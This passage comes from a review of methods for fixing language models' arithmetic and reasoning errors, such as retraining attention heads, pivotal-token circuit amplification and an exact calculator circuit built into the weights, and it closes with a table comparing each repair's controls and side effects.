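Zhang and colleagues disabled random heads as a control but don't report fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning any 32 heads might have fit the training problems nearly as well, and it would probably have preserved MMLU performance because it changes less than 1% of the parameters. They also used the same learning rate for both kinds of fine-tuning, which may have suited one better than the other. They located the heads they fine-tuned using sums the model got right, so these heads take part in arithmetic but are not necessarily where the errors arise.

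Other studies also find that a few heads matter far more than the rest, but suggest that "arithmetic heads" is too broad a label. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports zeroing each head of the original Llama 7B in turn. Only three heads lowered accuracy by 10 points or more when zeroed, and they affected different operations. Zeroing one head in layer 17 reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) finds that heads important for written reasoning have several overlapping jobs, and recommends separating these jobs before fine-tuning the heads as a unit.

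### Starting from the token that went wrong

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, begin with actual errors. Their problems come from GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with different names and numbers. The method has three steps:

1. Generate a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Feed longer and longer beginnings of the wrong one back to the model and let it finish each time. The first token that changes the final answer from right to wrong is the pivotal token.
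2. Give every attention head and MLP neuron a switch that doubles its output. Train the switches to raise the score of the right token over the pivotal one, with a penalty for each switch that is on.
3. Retrain only the components whose switches are on, again to raise the right token over the wrong one.

If the model gets the problem wrong by default, the first step is reversed, and the search is for the token that leads to the right answer. In one example, Gemma 2 9B correctly works out the numbers of boys and girls, then writes that 6 girls were absent, "but". It reaches the right answer if the next token is "the" and a wrong one if it is "no". There is no false equation at that point, and everything before it is worth keeping, so Hegde's 16% would not include this failure.

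The table gives percent accuracy on the test problems. LoRA, the comparison method, adds small matrices to the model's weights and trains them on ordinary solutions.

| Model | Original | Located components retrained | All components retrained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
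| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

Retraining all the components on the same pairs of tokens worked about as well as changing at most 1.59% of them, the small share that Prakash and colleagues emphasise, so locating the components didn't add to the gain. It also didn't make the change noticeably safer, since scores on MMLU and two other general tests moved by between −0.6 and +2.0 points with either method.

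Finding the right token did seem to help. When only the located components were retrained, using the pivotal token gave 1.8 to 8.5 points more than using the first token where the two solutions differ. So the useful part of the diagnosis here is the position in the written solution, which can be found without access to activations.

The test problems use the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the gains show that the models can handle new names and numbers, but not whether they can handle new kinds of problem. Prakash and colleagues also describe ThinkEdit, an earlier method that edits the heads responsible for overly short reasoning so that the model reasons for longer.

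### Adding an exact calculator

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, November 2026) skips the diagnosis. Sah leaves the model's own method of addition unchanged and builds an exact calculator into the weights alongside it. A program computes the new weights from formulas, without training or examples.

Sah gives the calculator its own space in the residual stream. The hidden states of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B each have 2,560 numbers, and Sah adds 1,140 to Granite's and 2,555 to Qwen's. The new weights detect a sum, difference or product of whole numbers with up to six digits, calculate the result in the added space, and raise the scores of the correct digits.

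One difficulty is that each layer first rescales the hidden state by a factor λ that varies from token to token, so a stored digit x arrives as λx. Sah stores a constant r alongside it, which arrives as λr, and uses a bank of MLP neurons to approximate the ratio:

λx / λr = x / r

The unknown factor cancels, and the circuit can read the digit.

On problems with one to six digits, Granite's accuracy rose from 15.7% to 97.1% and Qwen's from 47.3% to 99.5%. Sah also ran controls that most repairs lack. In a separate test, adding the extra space with an empty circuit left accuracy unchanged, at about 25% for Granite and 73% for Qwen, while the working circuit raised it to 96.7% and 99.7%. LoRA training on 12,800 examples reached only 42.2% and 61.7%. The circuit did not activate on any of the 11,134 texts it was supposed to ignore, and neither model showed a measurable loss of general ability.

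Making the models' arithmetic nearly perfect barely improved their scores on word problems. On GSM8K, Granite went from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen from 75.6% to 76.4%. One reason is that the circuit doesn't act on dollar amounts, decimals or chains of operations, which are common in word problems. The other is that the models' mistakes may not be in arithmetic. Prakash and colleagues read their models' errors and found that most were logical mistakes, and two thirds of the failures in Hegde's study contain no false equation.

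A repair can calculate correctly and still lower accuracy, as an early version of the circuit did. Granite normally writes numbers in tokens of up to three digits, but the circuit wrote one digit per token. On 60 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit's result was correct, but Granite misread the unfamiliar tokens, for example as decimals. Writing the results in Granite's usual tokens removed the problem.

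### Checks that a repair needs

A repair can raise accuracy even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. The most useful check is to make the same kind of change without using the diagnosis, for instance by zeroing random neurons, retraining random heads, retrying without an explanation or rewriting every question. A random change should match the diagnosis-based one in size and in how active the components it alters are.

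The test problems should not be used to choose the feature, layer or strength. They should also differ from the earlier problems in more than their numbers. It's important to count the answers the repair spoils as well as those it corrects, because Hegde's net gain of 8 came from 58 corrections and 50 new errors. If the change stays in place for other tasks, those need testing too.

Finally, a repair should remove a larger share of the errors it targets than of other errors. Wen and colleagues' carry correction did not do this.

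In the table, "new problems" are ones that played no part in designing or tuning the repair.

| Repair | What changes | Random or plain control | New problems | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 rewrites the question | No | Unclear | No |
| Meng and colleagues | 500 neurons set to zero | Yes, random neurons | Partly, more number pairs | No |
| Sandoval | Attention output in layer 10 | Other layers and heads | One other failing pair, not repaired | No |
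| Wen and colleagues | Two probes replace digits | Yes, a single probe did almost as well | Yes | Acts only on sums |
| Rai and colleagues (RASteer) | Selected heads amplified | Neurons and other heads | Yes | Yes, programming |
| Sun and colleagues | Flagged steps redone | No | Yes | Only on 22 correct steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | One feature clamped or amplified | No | No | No |
| Galichin and colleagues (ReasonScore) | One feature amplified | No | Yes, except MATH-500 | Only on science questions |
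| Li and colleagues | One direction added | No | Partly | No |
| Basu and colleagues (medicine) | Features clamped or a direction added | Yes, random features and directions | No | Yes, lost detections |
| Islah and colleagues | Token scores mixed or temperature raised | Yes, plain retry and random position | Yes | Only on other failed problems |
| Hegde | New attempt with matched examples | Yes, plain retry | Yes | Yes, spoiled answers |
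| Zhang and colleagues | 32 heads retrained | Full fine-tuning, but no random heads | Yes | Yes, general knowledge |
| Prakash and colleagues | Located components retrained | Yes, all components | Same templates, new numbers | Yes, general knowledge |
| Sah | Exact circuit added | Yes, empty circuit and LoRA | Yes | Yes, general ability and false triggers |
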